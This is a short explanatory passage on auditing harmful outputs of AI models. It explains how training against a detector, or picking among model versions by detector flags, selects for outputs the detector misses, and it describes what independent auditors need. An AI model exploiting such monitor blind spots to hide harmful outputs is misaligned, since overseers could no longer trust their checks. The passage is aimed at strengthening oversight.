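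This works only if the second detector catches many of the harmful completions that the first one misses. If it caught just 1% of them, it would flag 10 harmful completions before training and 20 after, among nearly 10,000 false flags each time. The developer also must not use the second detector to make any decision about the model. A developer who trains 20 versions and releases the one with the fewest flags from the second detector is selecting for that detector's mistakes too. The same applies to human labels, which stop being an independent check once the developer has trained on them.

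An outside auditor therefore needs more than the developer's flag counts. The auditor should be able to draw a random sample of unflagged outputs, read the conversations around them, and use detectors and labels that the developer has never had. Ball and colleagues also argue that auditors should have access to a model's weights, since their theorems rule out an external filter that works for every model. The theorems are a reason not to rely on outside testing alone, but they don't show that an auditor with the weights would find the hidden harm.
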